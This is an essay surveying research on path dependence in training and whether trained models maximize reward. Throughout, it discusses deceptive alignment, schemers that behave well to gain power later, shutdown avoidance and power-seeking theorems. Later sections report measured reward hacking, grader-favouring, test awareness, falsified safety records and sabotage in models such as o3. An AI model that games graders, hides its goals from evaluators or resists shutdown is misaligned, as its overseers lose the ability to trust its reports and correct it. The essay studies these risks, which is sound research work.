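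Jonathan Frankle and colleagues asked in 2020 how early the outcome of a training run becomes fixed. They paused training, made two copies of the network, and trained both to the end on the same data in different random orders. They then tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two trained copies. If the error did not rise along the line, the copies had ended in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. The order of the data stopped affecting which basin a copy ended in after about 3 per cent of training for an image classifier on the small CIFAR-10 dataset, and after about 20 per cent for a larger one on ImageNet.

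Networks in different basins can behave identically. For example, a model might multiply its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, with a target of 1 for the input 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same answer to every input, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), the loss is 1. Researchers therefore have to compare the models' answers to establish that training history affects behaviour.

Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen made 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, and trained each to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. On new examples of the same kind, all 100 were between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent accurate. The researchers then tested them on pairs of sentences in which two people swap roles. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though the words are the same. Accuracy on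 these pairs ranged from zero to 66 per cent.

Apparently a model could do almost equally well on the original task by checking whether the words overlapped or by tracking who did what, and chance determined how much each copy relied on word overlap. This is good evidence that solutions with nearly equal scores can have different consequences, but weaker evidence about early training, because the seed also determined the order of examples throughout the run.

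### Fifty pretraining runs

Researchers can now repeat such comparisons on pretraining itself. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) contains ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model where the loss had spiked.

Agreement on individual questions was only moderate. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 steps, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If the answers were spread evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models gave the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. Models with similar average scores can therefore differ on many of the questions they get right.

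Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared next-token predictions across five of the seeds at each size, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also used in the penalty on moving away from a starting policy. The runs became more alike between steps 16 and 256, while they were learning how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as each began to use context in its own way, and slowly converged again after that. The loss fell throughout, so the models improved even while they were diverging.

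Larger models returned to agreement faster. The smallest ended up disagreeing about as much as they had at the start, and on rare words the models disagreed more after training than before it. They agreed much more on common words and on grammatical ones such as "the".

Only one set of predictions achieves the lowest possible pretraining loss on the kind of text the model sees in training, so if two models disagree about such text, at least one has fallen short of that minimum. This fits the finding that larger models agree more. Two models can disagree and both still be optimal only on inputs that the training text does not cover, and a chatbot's users may well supply some.

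The same runs can be used to test whether a partly trained model predicts the final one. Van der Wal and colleagues summarized how the weights of each run changed and used the summaries to predict its final accuracy. For the largest model, the predictions were accurate when the summaries covered the whole run, but they were reliable only with at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. The two unusual runs had begun to deviate long before their scores dropped, but this method could not use those early signs to predict the outcome early.

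### Differences that only further training reveals

Two models that give the same answers now may still respond differently to further training. If the two-weight models that ended at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) are both trained to answer 0 to the input (1, 0), their weights become (0, 0.5) and (0, 0.1), because only *w*₁ affects that answer. Their losses on the original example rise from zero to 0.25 and 0.81. The first model forgets less, which could not have been predicted from the earlier losses alone.

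Feng, Ghosal and colleagues found this pattern in language models (*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, 2026). They pretrained small models on web text, then trained them on texts about music and finally on texts about chemistry. Some models had seen part or all of the music data during pretraining. The music stage continued until the held-out loss stopped improving, so all the models finished it with almost the same loss on music. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more of the music data during pretraining had lower losses on music.

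The models with early exposure had also seen more music in total, which could explain the result. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every model saw each music text exactly once, either during pretraining or afterwards. Moving some of the music into pretraining made the models worse at music at first but better at it after the chemistry training, so timing mattered in its own right. Most of these experiments used models with only 135 million weights, although the general benefit of early exposure also appeared in models with a billion.

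*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a similar result for a safety habit, reflecting on whether a text is safe. Some models learned the habit only in post-training (the stages after pretraining), while others also practiced it in pretraining. Further training quickly erased the habit in the first group, but it lasted better in the second. The second group both started earlier and practiced more, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

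Reinforcement learning may also tend to keep a model close to its earlier behaviour. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues finding that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs favours the policy closest to the starting model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Similarly, gradient descent on the two weights went to the nearest solution. Much of what a model learned in pretraining could therefore survive even without an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model.

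A different mechanism can produce the same observable result. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that many current models finish reinforcement learning without exploiting grader flaws that would have earned them more reward, because they never tried to. Their behaviour stays close to what pretraining produced, but more exploration could change it. That makes it a shortfall, unlike the tie between the two weights, which would remain after more training on the same example.

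### When to add examples of good behaviour

These findings have a practical use in alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers normally teach a model how an assistant should behave only after pretraining. If what a model learns early lasts longer, starting sooner might be better. Several groups tested this in 2026 by varying when the relevant text appeared in training.

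Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained models on ordinary safe text and added safety material either from the start or after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. The material included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and examples of refusals. When the models generated text in the usual way, those given the material after 20 or 60 per cent were the safest. After further training on mathematics problems, which can accidentally weaken safe behaviour, those given it after 20 per cent did best.

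The ranking changed with a different method of generating text. Some training documents contained a special tag marking harmful content, so a program could have the model draft several continuations at once and drop those after which it was likely to produce the tag. Starting at 0 per cent generally worked best with this filtering. But when the researchers optimized strings of characters to break through the model's safeguards, the later starts held up better, even with the filtering.

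A later start also meant less safety material in total, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of timing. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make models safer. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but a combination of an ideal amount and an ideal time could still produce the same pattern.

Two other experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether an early start is necessary. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights and added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. Each test question described a scenario and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned (for example, avoiding shutdown or acquiring power). On questions related to the documents, before post-training, models trained without the documents chose the misaligned action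 45 per cent of the time, and models trained with them did so 9 per cent of the time. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34 and 9 per cent.

Showing models the documents early added little to this effect. Models that saw them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2 per cent of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2 per cent for models that saw them only in the final 1 per cent of training. The late approach used about a tenth as much synthetic text.

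In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for early training. They wrote a list of principles and had another model follow it in writing short first-person reflections on about a tenth of the pretraining documents. One version of their model learned from these reflections throughout pretraining, the other only near the end. Both versions learned from the same tokens and had the same post-training, although the late version reread the documents as context for the reflections.

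The larger models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the early version chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late version. In the smaller models, which had 1.7 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens, the difference was only about 4 points. The early version also did better on difficult questions about the principles, by 14 points at the larger scale and 7 at the smaller. But late reflections protected the model at least as well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make it comply with harmful requests.

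Model size alone cannot explain why the two studies' results differ, because Tice and colleagues used the larger models and found the smaller difference. The tests may explain part of the discrepancy. Tice and colleagues generated documents for about two-thirds of their questions, whereas the dilemmas in the other study required the model to apply its principles to unfamiliar cases. Late training may be enough for situations similar to the training material but less effective for less similar ones.

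Chance is another possible explanation. Both groups did only one training run per condition, so they could not measure how much the results vary between seeds. A 2-point difference might easily disappear in a second run. A 19-point difference probably would not, but the hundred copies of BERT show that models with almost equal ordinary scores can differ greatly on an unfamiliar test.

### When later training wins

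The early advantage that Minder and colleagues found also depended on post-training. It appeared on the dilemmas only if the post-training answers resembled the reflections from pretraining, and most of it disappeared with ordinary answers. The researchers also trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. This weakened the values of every version, though the early one kept its lead, and raised the success rates of simple jailbreaks from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the chemistry data largely repaired the damage in all the models.

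Later training sometimes reverses an early effect. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on extra documents about AI systems that behave badly. Before post-training, it chose the misaligned action 51 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the ordinary model. After both models had the same post-training, it did so less often than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may have made it easier for post-training to target. If so, the early documents had a lasting influence, but one opposite to their initial effect.

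*The Magic Correlations* (2026) looked for such reversals in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It compared models pretrained on nine different mixtures of data, before and after further training. In models with 240 million weights, the mixtures that gave good calibration on commonsense questions before further training tended to give it afterwards, with a correlation of 0.73. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.41. With only nine mixtures, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, although it was almost the same, −0.40, in models with a billion weights.

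*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) connects the text a model sees at the end of pretraining with how later training changes its tendency to refuse requests. The part of a model's history that matters most for its future can therefore come late in pretraining.

### Hubinger's two pictures of training

Path dependence bears on what goals, if any, a highly capable model would have. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger described training as highly path dependent if similar runs can end with very different models, so that predicting the result requires following the steps that led there. Under low path dependence, similar runs all end with essentially the same simple solution. Hubinger regarded the two as ends of a continuum and leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

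For high path dependence, Hubinger cited the BERT experiment and the way identical set-ups in reinforcement learning sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. For low path dependence, his main example was grokking, in which a small network trained on arithmetic gets new problems wrong for a very long time, then learns a method that solves them all. Whatever it did before then seems not to matter. He also cited work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared gradient descent with drawing weights at random until a network happened to fit the data. The two methods produced particular solutions with roughly similar probabilities, which suggests that the route gradient descent took had little influence.

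Hubinger then asked which of three kinds of model would result from training. The first has the goal its developers intended. The second aims at whatever the developers want and works out what that is. The third, a deceptively aligned model, has some other long-term goal and behaves well so that training won't change that goal. He assumed that all three behave perfectly in training, so they are tied in the same sense as the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1).

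If path dependence is high, the outcome depends on which kind of model gradient descent can reach most easily. Hubinger expects a model to begin with rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment, an agent learned to run to the right-hand edge of a video game because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. Refining such a substitute takes many steps, each with a smaller benefit than the last, but turning it into a long-term goal might take only a small change. A model that understood its situation would then do whatever training rewarded so that it could pursue that goal later. Its score would no longer depend on which goal it had, so gradient descent would tend to leave the goal from early training in place, just as it never changed the difference between the two weights.

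If path dependence is low, the outcome depends on which finished model is simplest and fastest to run. There are far more arbitrary long-term goals than correct ones, and Hubinger argues that the simplest arbitrary goal takes less to specify than a complicated intended goal. Simplicity therefore favours the deceptive model, but speed counts against it because that model has to work out each time why good behaviour serves its goal.

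Path dependence also affects safety testing. If it is high, a check halfway through training could reveal properties that last into the final model, but another company's slightly different recipe might produce a model with other goals. If it is low, late changes could make the early check worthless, but one company's results would be a good guide to another's.

Both arguments depend heavily on the assumption that the model behaves perfectly in training. Hubinger expects ever more demanding training to approach that limit, but actual training stops short of it. A model with a rough substitute for the intended goal may keep that substitute because training ends before the remaining errors are penalized enough to change it. The influence of early training would then persist without any deception.

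Later evidence fits neither picture completely. Minder and colleagues' reflections had a lasting effect when they came early, as high path dependence predicts. But in Wilam's code model, the units carrying out a task kept changing while performance stayed the same, so behaviour can last even if the early mechanisms behind it do not. *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference presentation, compared networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily on three small tasks. Its title suggests another mixed result, in which the networks had the same features but arranged them differently.

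None of these experiments measured long-term goals. The alignment studies mostly recorded which of two written actions a fairly small model preferred, and a model can prefer the safer one without having a goal that extends beyond the question. A more capable model's existing preferences may also influence its further training if its behaviour helps determine the examples and rewards it receives. Experiments in which researchers fix all the data in advance cannot detect that kind of path dependence.

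## Whether a trained model may be called a maximizer

Incomplete training and the lasting effects of early training both suggest that trained models are not maximizers. With Grafen's condition, one can turn the suggestion into an argument:

1. A process that shapes things justifies calling its products maximizers only where no selectable variation remains.
2. Training stands to models as selection stands to organisms.
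3. Training stops before models reach that state.
4. The shortfall and the model's early history affect what it does.

If all four premises are true, models are maximizers only in a limit they never reach. Each premise has some merit but needs qualification.

### What a process can show about its products

Grafen's Link 1 supports the word "only" in the first premise. A population of optimal individuals has neither scope nor potential for selection, so if either remains, at least one individual does not have the best phenotype in the feasible set.

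Training can raise a model's expected reward without making the model a maximizer. Link 3 describes selection in progress, and a claim about the direction of that process can be true long before it ends. In a table of logits with fixed rewards, for example, small enough exact gradient steps keep raising the expected reward. But "maximizer" describes the model that training produces. If training raises a model's success rate from 20 to 40 per cent, anyone who predicts that the model will give the rewarded answer will still be wrong more often than right.

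Prediction may not need an exact maximum either. Male dung flies stop mating about five minutes earlier than Parker and Stuart calculated, but the calculation is still useful. This reply works where a small loss of score means a small change in behaviour, but that isn't always so. A software agent that can earn between 0 and 1 on each task and averages 0.01 less than the best possible score might write slightly untidy code every time, or it might do 99 tasks perfectly and delete the user's files on the hundredth. Treating the agent as optimal is safe only in the first case, though it is nearly optimal in both.

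The reward a model earns can also be evidence of whether it is a maximizer. If the highest reward for a task is 1 and a model always earns 1, its behaviour on that task is optimal, whatever training did to produce it. The first premise is therefore sound only for conclusions that rest on the training process alone.

### Whether the argument needs biology

Many writers would reject the comparison in the second premise. *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, criticizes what it calls the creature frame, the expectation that any intelligent system will pursue its own goals and preserve itself as animals do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers another explanation for models' human-like behaviour, called the persona selection model. On this theory, a model learns to portray human-like characters while it learns to predict text, and later training builds on one of them.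 A model's behaviour would then depend heavily on the characters in its training text, as well as on what earned reward.

These objections count against inferring a model's character from an animal's, but the argument relies only on the point that a process of local improvement can stop or stall before it reaches the best available result. Groups of equally rewarded answers show this for training without any comparison to organisms. The second premise is doubtful as a general statement, especially for pretraining, but the argument doesn't require it. Biology provides a well-studied example of the same gap between improvement and optimality, and Grafen's proofs show how much one has to assume to close it.

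### Near the maximum on some tasks

The third premise is mostly right about large models trained on broad objectives, but it does not hold for every model and every task. For example, a table of logits with a penalty for moving away from its starting policy can converge to the exact maximum of its objective, and a language model can earn full reward on a set of easy problems.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 99 per cent of the time on one half of its tasks and 20 per cent of the time on the other. Its average is 59.5 per cent, which is far from its success rate on either half. Working out which answer earns the reward predicts the model's behaviour quite well on the first half but usually fails on the second. It is more useful to ask on which tasks a model is close to optimal than whether the model as a whole is a maximizer. Birch similarly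 proposes asking which of an organism's traits are close to optimal.

### Maximizing something else

A model could also maximize something other than its training objective. The agent that learned to run to the right-hand edge of a video game, where the coin always was, might be very good at getting to the edge. In training, "it maximizes coins" and "it maximizes distance to the right" predict the same behavior, but only the second still predicts what the agent does once somebody moves the coin.

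Calling a trained model a maximizer is uninformative unless something constrains the choice of function it is said to maximize. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that any agent counts as maximizing a function that assigns 1 to exactly what it does and 0 to everything else. That description is true of a thermostat, a chess program and a stone, and it predicts nothing. A maximand is useful if it is much simpler than a list of the model's actions and correctly predicts what the model will do in new situations.

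Whether training converged does not determine whether a model has a maximand of this kind. The agent in the video game could fall well short of maximizing its training objective and still pursue the right-hand edge very effectively. The conclusion of the four-premise argument therefore applies only to the training objective.

### Turner on reward and convergence

Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people misunderstand what reward does. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes his two main claims. The first is that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. The second is that reward's actual effect is "chiseling cognition into the agent's network", so it is not a statement of how good an outcome is. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens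 whatever computations led it to do so. Those computations were probably about rubbish and bins, and there is no particular reason to expect that they were about reward.

Convergence theorems seem to contradict this, since they guarantee that certain algorithms end with a policy that maximizes reward. Turner's answer starts from one such algorithm, value iteration, which estimates the value of every situation and repeatedly updates each estimate from those of the situations that can follow. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 that is ten steps away is worth about 35 now. After enough updates, the estimate for the present situation includes that reward, and the resulting policy leads to it rather than to a nearby reward of 5.

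Turner argues that if taking a drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, value iteration would eventually lead everyone to go there. People don't go, because they learn from experience and many have never tried the drug. The theorems for agents that learn from experience typically require the agent to keep trying every action. An AI system that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself, so Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to real-world AI systems.

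Another of his examples shows how a policy can then get stuck. An agent has always earned a reward of 1 for reaching a raspberry, but it can now enter a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. Suppose it enters the maze once in a million attempts. In a training run of 1,000 attempts, it has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the blueberry. Otherwise every attempt earns 1, so the advantages are all zero and the policy does not change, even though it earns only a hundredth of the available reward.

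One reply is that this is only a practical limitation, and that reinforcement learning would produce reward-maximizing agents if it ran long enough. Turner doubts that "long enough" has a clear meaning. One would have to specify where the unlimited data came from and whether the agent could influence its own training. An agent that set its own step size to zero would converge on whatever policy it had at the time, whether or not that policy had the best score. This is a serious problem for claims about the limit of training in the open world, but not for claims about training on a fixed set of problems with a fixed grader, where the limit is well defined.

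Critics have also replied that a policy's better score is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to find it, though not a guarantee. Because graders make mistakes, a model that understands its situation and works out what the grader will reward can score higher than one that simply tries to do the task, so training should favour it over time. The critics add that an agent able to foresee how the blueberry would change it could also foresee the reward of 100, and might go and get it.

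A third reply is that an algorithm with no representation of reward can produce a network that tracks reward. In a simple example, one lever pays out 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and they occasionally swap. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull whichever lever paid more in training. A network that receives its past payouts as input can learn when to switch. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the levers have just swapped, the odds of a swap are 64 to 99 after three failures in a row and 256 to 99 after four, because each failure of the previously better lever is four times as likely after a swap. A well-trained network would switch at about the fourth failure, although its weights no longer change. Unlike the simple network, it has learned a way of pursuing payouts.

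Turner has since changed his view on one point, writing in 2025 that he had not realized in 2022 how pretraining on text could give a model thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen those thoughts, and he accepts that experiments have to settle how often this happens.

Turner is right about exploration, and the uniform groups in language-model training support this. His argument differs from the four-premise one because it is mainly about what a model pursues, and a model could earn all the available reward without pursuing it. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* largely accepts his claims, but its title makes a point they omit, that developers pursue reward. If a training run stalls with a poor score, developers can change the recipe and try again, so the shortfall may shrink from one model to the next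 even if no run gets close to the limit.

### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris have tried to combine selection for reward with the influences that Turner emphasizes. Their model concerns cognitive patterns, computations inside an AI system that affect its actions. A pattern's influence is how differently the system would act without it. A pattern gains influence when the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it.

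To predict which patterns will gain influence, one draws a graph of causes and effects. In one example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second model trained to grade answers. Reward determines which patterns have influence once the developer deploys the agent. Some of the tests are wrong, so a pattern that aims at correct code will fail them and get less reward than one that aims at passing every test and scoring well with the reward model.

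The prediction depends on both fitness, in this sense, and what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, which are all the other influences that make some patterns more likely than others. Pretraining is one such influence, and a preference for simple or fast computations may be another. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the combination to Bayesian inference, in which evidence revises a prior belief without replacing it. They expect even dangerously capable systems to fall short of maximal fitness, because nobody will have optimized their behaviour arbitrarily hard.

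The formula for training with a penalty, in which an answer's final probability is proportional to π₀e^(*R*/β), can illustrate how much the strength of optimization matters. This requires pretending that training selects whole motivations the way it selects answers. Suppose the motivation the developer intended starts with a probability of 90 per cent but earns a reward of only 0.95 because the grader is flawed. A reward-seeker starts at 8 per cent, and a schemer, which behaves well in training only to gain power later, starts at 2 per cent. Both earn a reward of 1.

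| Optimization | Intended | Reward-seeker | Schemer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.955 |
| Moderate (β = 0.1) | 85% | 12% | 3% | 0.958 |
| Strong (β = 0.01) | 6% | 75% | 19% | 0.997 |
| Limit (β → 0) | 0% | 80% | 20% | 1 |

The numbers are invented, and motivations are not really separate options with fixed probabilities, but the table shows how much a small shortfall can matter. With moderate optimization, the average reward is about 4 per cent below the maximum, and the intended motivation is still by far the most likely. With strong optimization, the shortfall and the probability of the intended motivation both fall almost to zero. This supports the fourth premise and also shows that a shortfall can be good for safety.

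### Motives that convergence would not separate

In the table, the reward-seeker stays four times as likely as the schemer however strong the optimization is, because both earn full reward and training does not favor either. More generally, Mallen and Shlegeris describe three families of motivation that would all be maximally fit in their basic model.

Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to selection, such as reward. Schemers want something that being selected would help them get, such as long-term power. Kludges are collections of narrower drives that together produce the best score, perhaps one drive for each kind of grader the developer uses. In training, all three would exploit the same flaws in the tests. A perfectly converged model could therefore be any of them, and we could not tell what it wanted just from knowing that it maximized its training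 objective.

The families are likely to differ after training. Redwood Research discusses an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training in an isolated setting and watch what it does. A model whose only goal is reward in the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if the developers then decide not to release it. A model that aims for influence after release should decline. If developers train away whatever such tests reveal, they may be left with models that pass in order to be released.

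A training score may not distinguish one kind of fitness-seeker from another. If reward comes only at the end of an attempt and is not discounted, a model that cares about the whole episode would behave identically to one that cares only about the return on its present action. Redwood Research thinks the second might be safer, because taking over the world with a single action would be nearly impossible.

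Some critics of the model object to counting how many possible goals would make an AI a schemer, because the count is uninformative without evidence about which goals neural networks tend to learn. Others point out that developers also shape an AI's motives through text, for example by training it on documents about its own character, and doubt that selection by behaviour describes this well. Mallen replied that the causal graph can include such training, though the selection mechanism might be complicated. Including it makes the model more general but harder to test.

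In a 2026 clarification, Mallen accepted the further criticism that the model leaves out reflection, and that a system's own deliberation about what it wants might be the main cause of its motives. Mallen also expects cultural processes to matter once AI systems share memories and communicate over long periods, much as culture explains many human motives that genetic selection does not. If so, an AI system's motives could change after its release, and even an exact account of how training ended would not be enough to predict them. Mallen and Shlegeris had already conceded that strong path dependence would make their approach much less useful.

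### Risk arguments that assume optimal policies

Some of the best-known arguments about AI risk concern agents that actually maximize. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about such agents in a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. The paper defines a state's power roughly as the best result an agent could achieve from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions.

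A small case shows how the proof works. An agent that seeks the highest long-run average reward can either let itself be switched off, which leaves it in the state Off forever, or stay on and settle in state A or B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Off gets the highest reward in two of them, and A or B does in the other four. In general, whenever Off is best, swapping its reward with A's makes A best, so at least as many assignments favour staying on as favour being switched off. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best available reward averages 1/2 for an agent that is off and 2/3 for one that can still choose between A and B.

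"Most reward functions" here means most ways of shuffling rewards between states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't choose rewards at random. They say that their results apply only to optimal policies, and that "even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal" in complex environments. They expected the main conclusions to carry over to trained agents, but had not proved this.

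One way to extend the result is to allow a small shortfall. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, includes a theorem that carries power-seeking over from optimal policies to policies whose value is within ε of the best. How much survives depends on ε. If there are *n* states besides Off, with independent random rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that Off is within ε of the best is

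ε + (1 − ε^(*n*+1)) / (*n* + 1)

| Other states | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 34% | 43% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10.1% |

An optimal agent with 999 alternatives to being switched off would accept it for only one reward function in a thousand. An agent that could fall 0.1 short of optimal might accept it for one in ten. The tendency to stay on is still strong, but the exceptions are a hundred times as common. Near-optimality therefore supports the general tendency but is much less useful for estimating how rare the exceptions are.

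Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They consider retargetable decision-making procedures, which roughly means procedures that can be redirected to different outcomes by changing their parameters. The swapping argument doesn't require an agent to be good at getting reward. Suppose an agent usually ends in a state with high reward but often makes mistakes, and treats Off, A and B alike apart from their rewards. Averaged over the six assignments of rewards to these states, it must end in Off exactly one-third of the time, however many mistakes it makes.

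This makes the theorem more widely applicable but less alarming. An agent that picked one of the three states at random would also avoid Off two-thirds of the time. An agent is dangerous only if it can stay on when people try to stop it, and retargetability alone does not imply that it can.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) addresses what an agent learns from a particular training run. Suppose that in training the agent never reached shutdown or a certain other state that it could return to repeatedly. Swapping the values that a goal assigns to these two states would not change any reward the agent received in training, so both goals fit the training data equally well, like the two-weight models with the same loss. But the agent can visit shutdown only once, whereas a state worth 1 at every step adds up to 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. The goal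 that values the repeatable state therefore gives a much stronger reason to avoid shutdown. The result holds under further assumptions about the agent, so it does not show that any actual model has such a goal.

Other arguments start from goals and planning ability instead of a maximized training objective. *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, describes a box that displays a number for how well the world is going and a camera that reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent cannot tell from past experience whether its reward depends on the number on the box or on what the camera reads. A sufficiently advanced planner would find out, for instance by holding a higher number in front of the camera, and would then have a reason to protect its control of the reward. The argument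 requires very capable planning towards reward, which is different from having converged in training. Turner's objection applies directly, because an agent that does not care about reward would have no reason to try the experiment.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) likewise argues that advanced policies will probably develop broad goals that differ from what people want, and that many such goals give reasons to seek power. The argument requires competence in new situations, but a model could have such a goal whether or not its training had converged. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is useful for many goals but doubts how much this helps to predict what an agent will do. Often none of an agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others, so the general tendency does not indicate which one it will choose. The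 prediction becomes more reliable if the agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

Stopping training before convergence thus weakens the original theorems more than the wider case for concern. A model can fall far short of the best possible reward and still be better than people at achieving its goals.

### Reward-seeking as training continues

Experiments can now test whether reinforcement learning makes models aim at reward more. The promise-breaking results from OpenAI's o3 run suggest that it does, but in that task, following the grader also meant finishing the job. Højmark and colleagues also tested purely stylistic choices, such as whether a program uses single or double quotation marks. They taught copies of each version that the grader favored one style while users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law favored the other.

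The model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, on average, across 14 coding tests and four versions from the run. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when two of the other authorities conflicted, so later versions probably weren't just better at absorbing the documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two, so it may depend on the kind of task.

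Training models to exploit flaws in their graders, which is known as reward hacking, had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained versions of two open models to do this. Højmark and colleagues found that the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Reward hacking is still different from reward-seeking, because a model can learn to skip difficult tests out of habit, without any idea of a grader.

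*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) examined the written reasoning of the o3 versions. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that the scenario looked like a test of alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this stage of training included no such tests. The model also speculated more about how its answers would be scored, even on a test where its reasoning stayed about the same length. Yet the observed rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments remained very low. A model can therefore think increasingly about reward without obtaining much of it by cheating.

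*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple test in which the model had to output the kind of number the user asked for, while a stray field in the prompt indicated that a different kind would earn reward. The late version of the model followed the field more often than the early one, sometimes even after a warning that a person would review its reasoning. It ignored the field when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward". It could also decode the hint when it was written in an extremely obscure programming language.

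These results are hard to explain if reward only strengthens habits unrelated to reward. But they do not show the model's ultimate goal, because a schemer and a model that values reward for its own sake could both follow the field. The accompanying discussion concludes that "we can't tell what it is". Mallen and Shlegeris predicted this difficulty for fully converged models, and it already arises in one far from convergence.

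Later training changed the behaviour a great deal, though unevenly. In a test where the model could falsify safety records, OpenAI found that the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2 per cent late in the reinforcement-learning run to 0.7 per cent in the released o3, and visible reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. On an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. OpenAI's researchers do not yet know whether the model stopped thinking about oversight in the first test or only stopped writing about it.

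How far reward hacking spreads into other bad behaviour also seems to depend on the training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes how, in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model synthetic documents and then trained it in the company's own coding environments. Reward hacking there led to sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. More varied safety training prevented this, as did stopping the hacking. In the paper's own setting, which used reinforcement learning alone, reward hacking appeared without misalignment that severe.

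Other studies have measured whether a rising training score brings a model closer to what its developers want. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave language models tasks with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Reinforcement learning reliably raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden measure, and sometimes made it worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing against a reward model. The reward model's score rose throughout, while performance on outside tests eventually declined. So a model can come closer to maximizing its training objective while getting worse at what its developers want it to do.

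Baldo and colleagues reduced the problem by having another language model review the answers during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. The penalties allowed training to continue for longer and improved results on the outside tests. Each new penalty changed the objective, so the model was never approaching the maximum of a single fixed objective.
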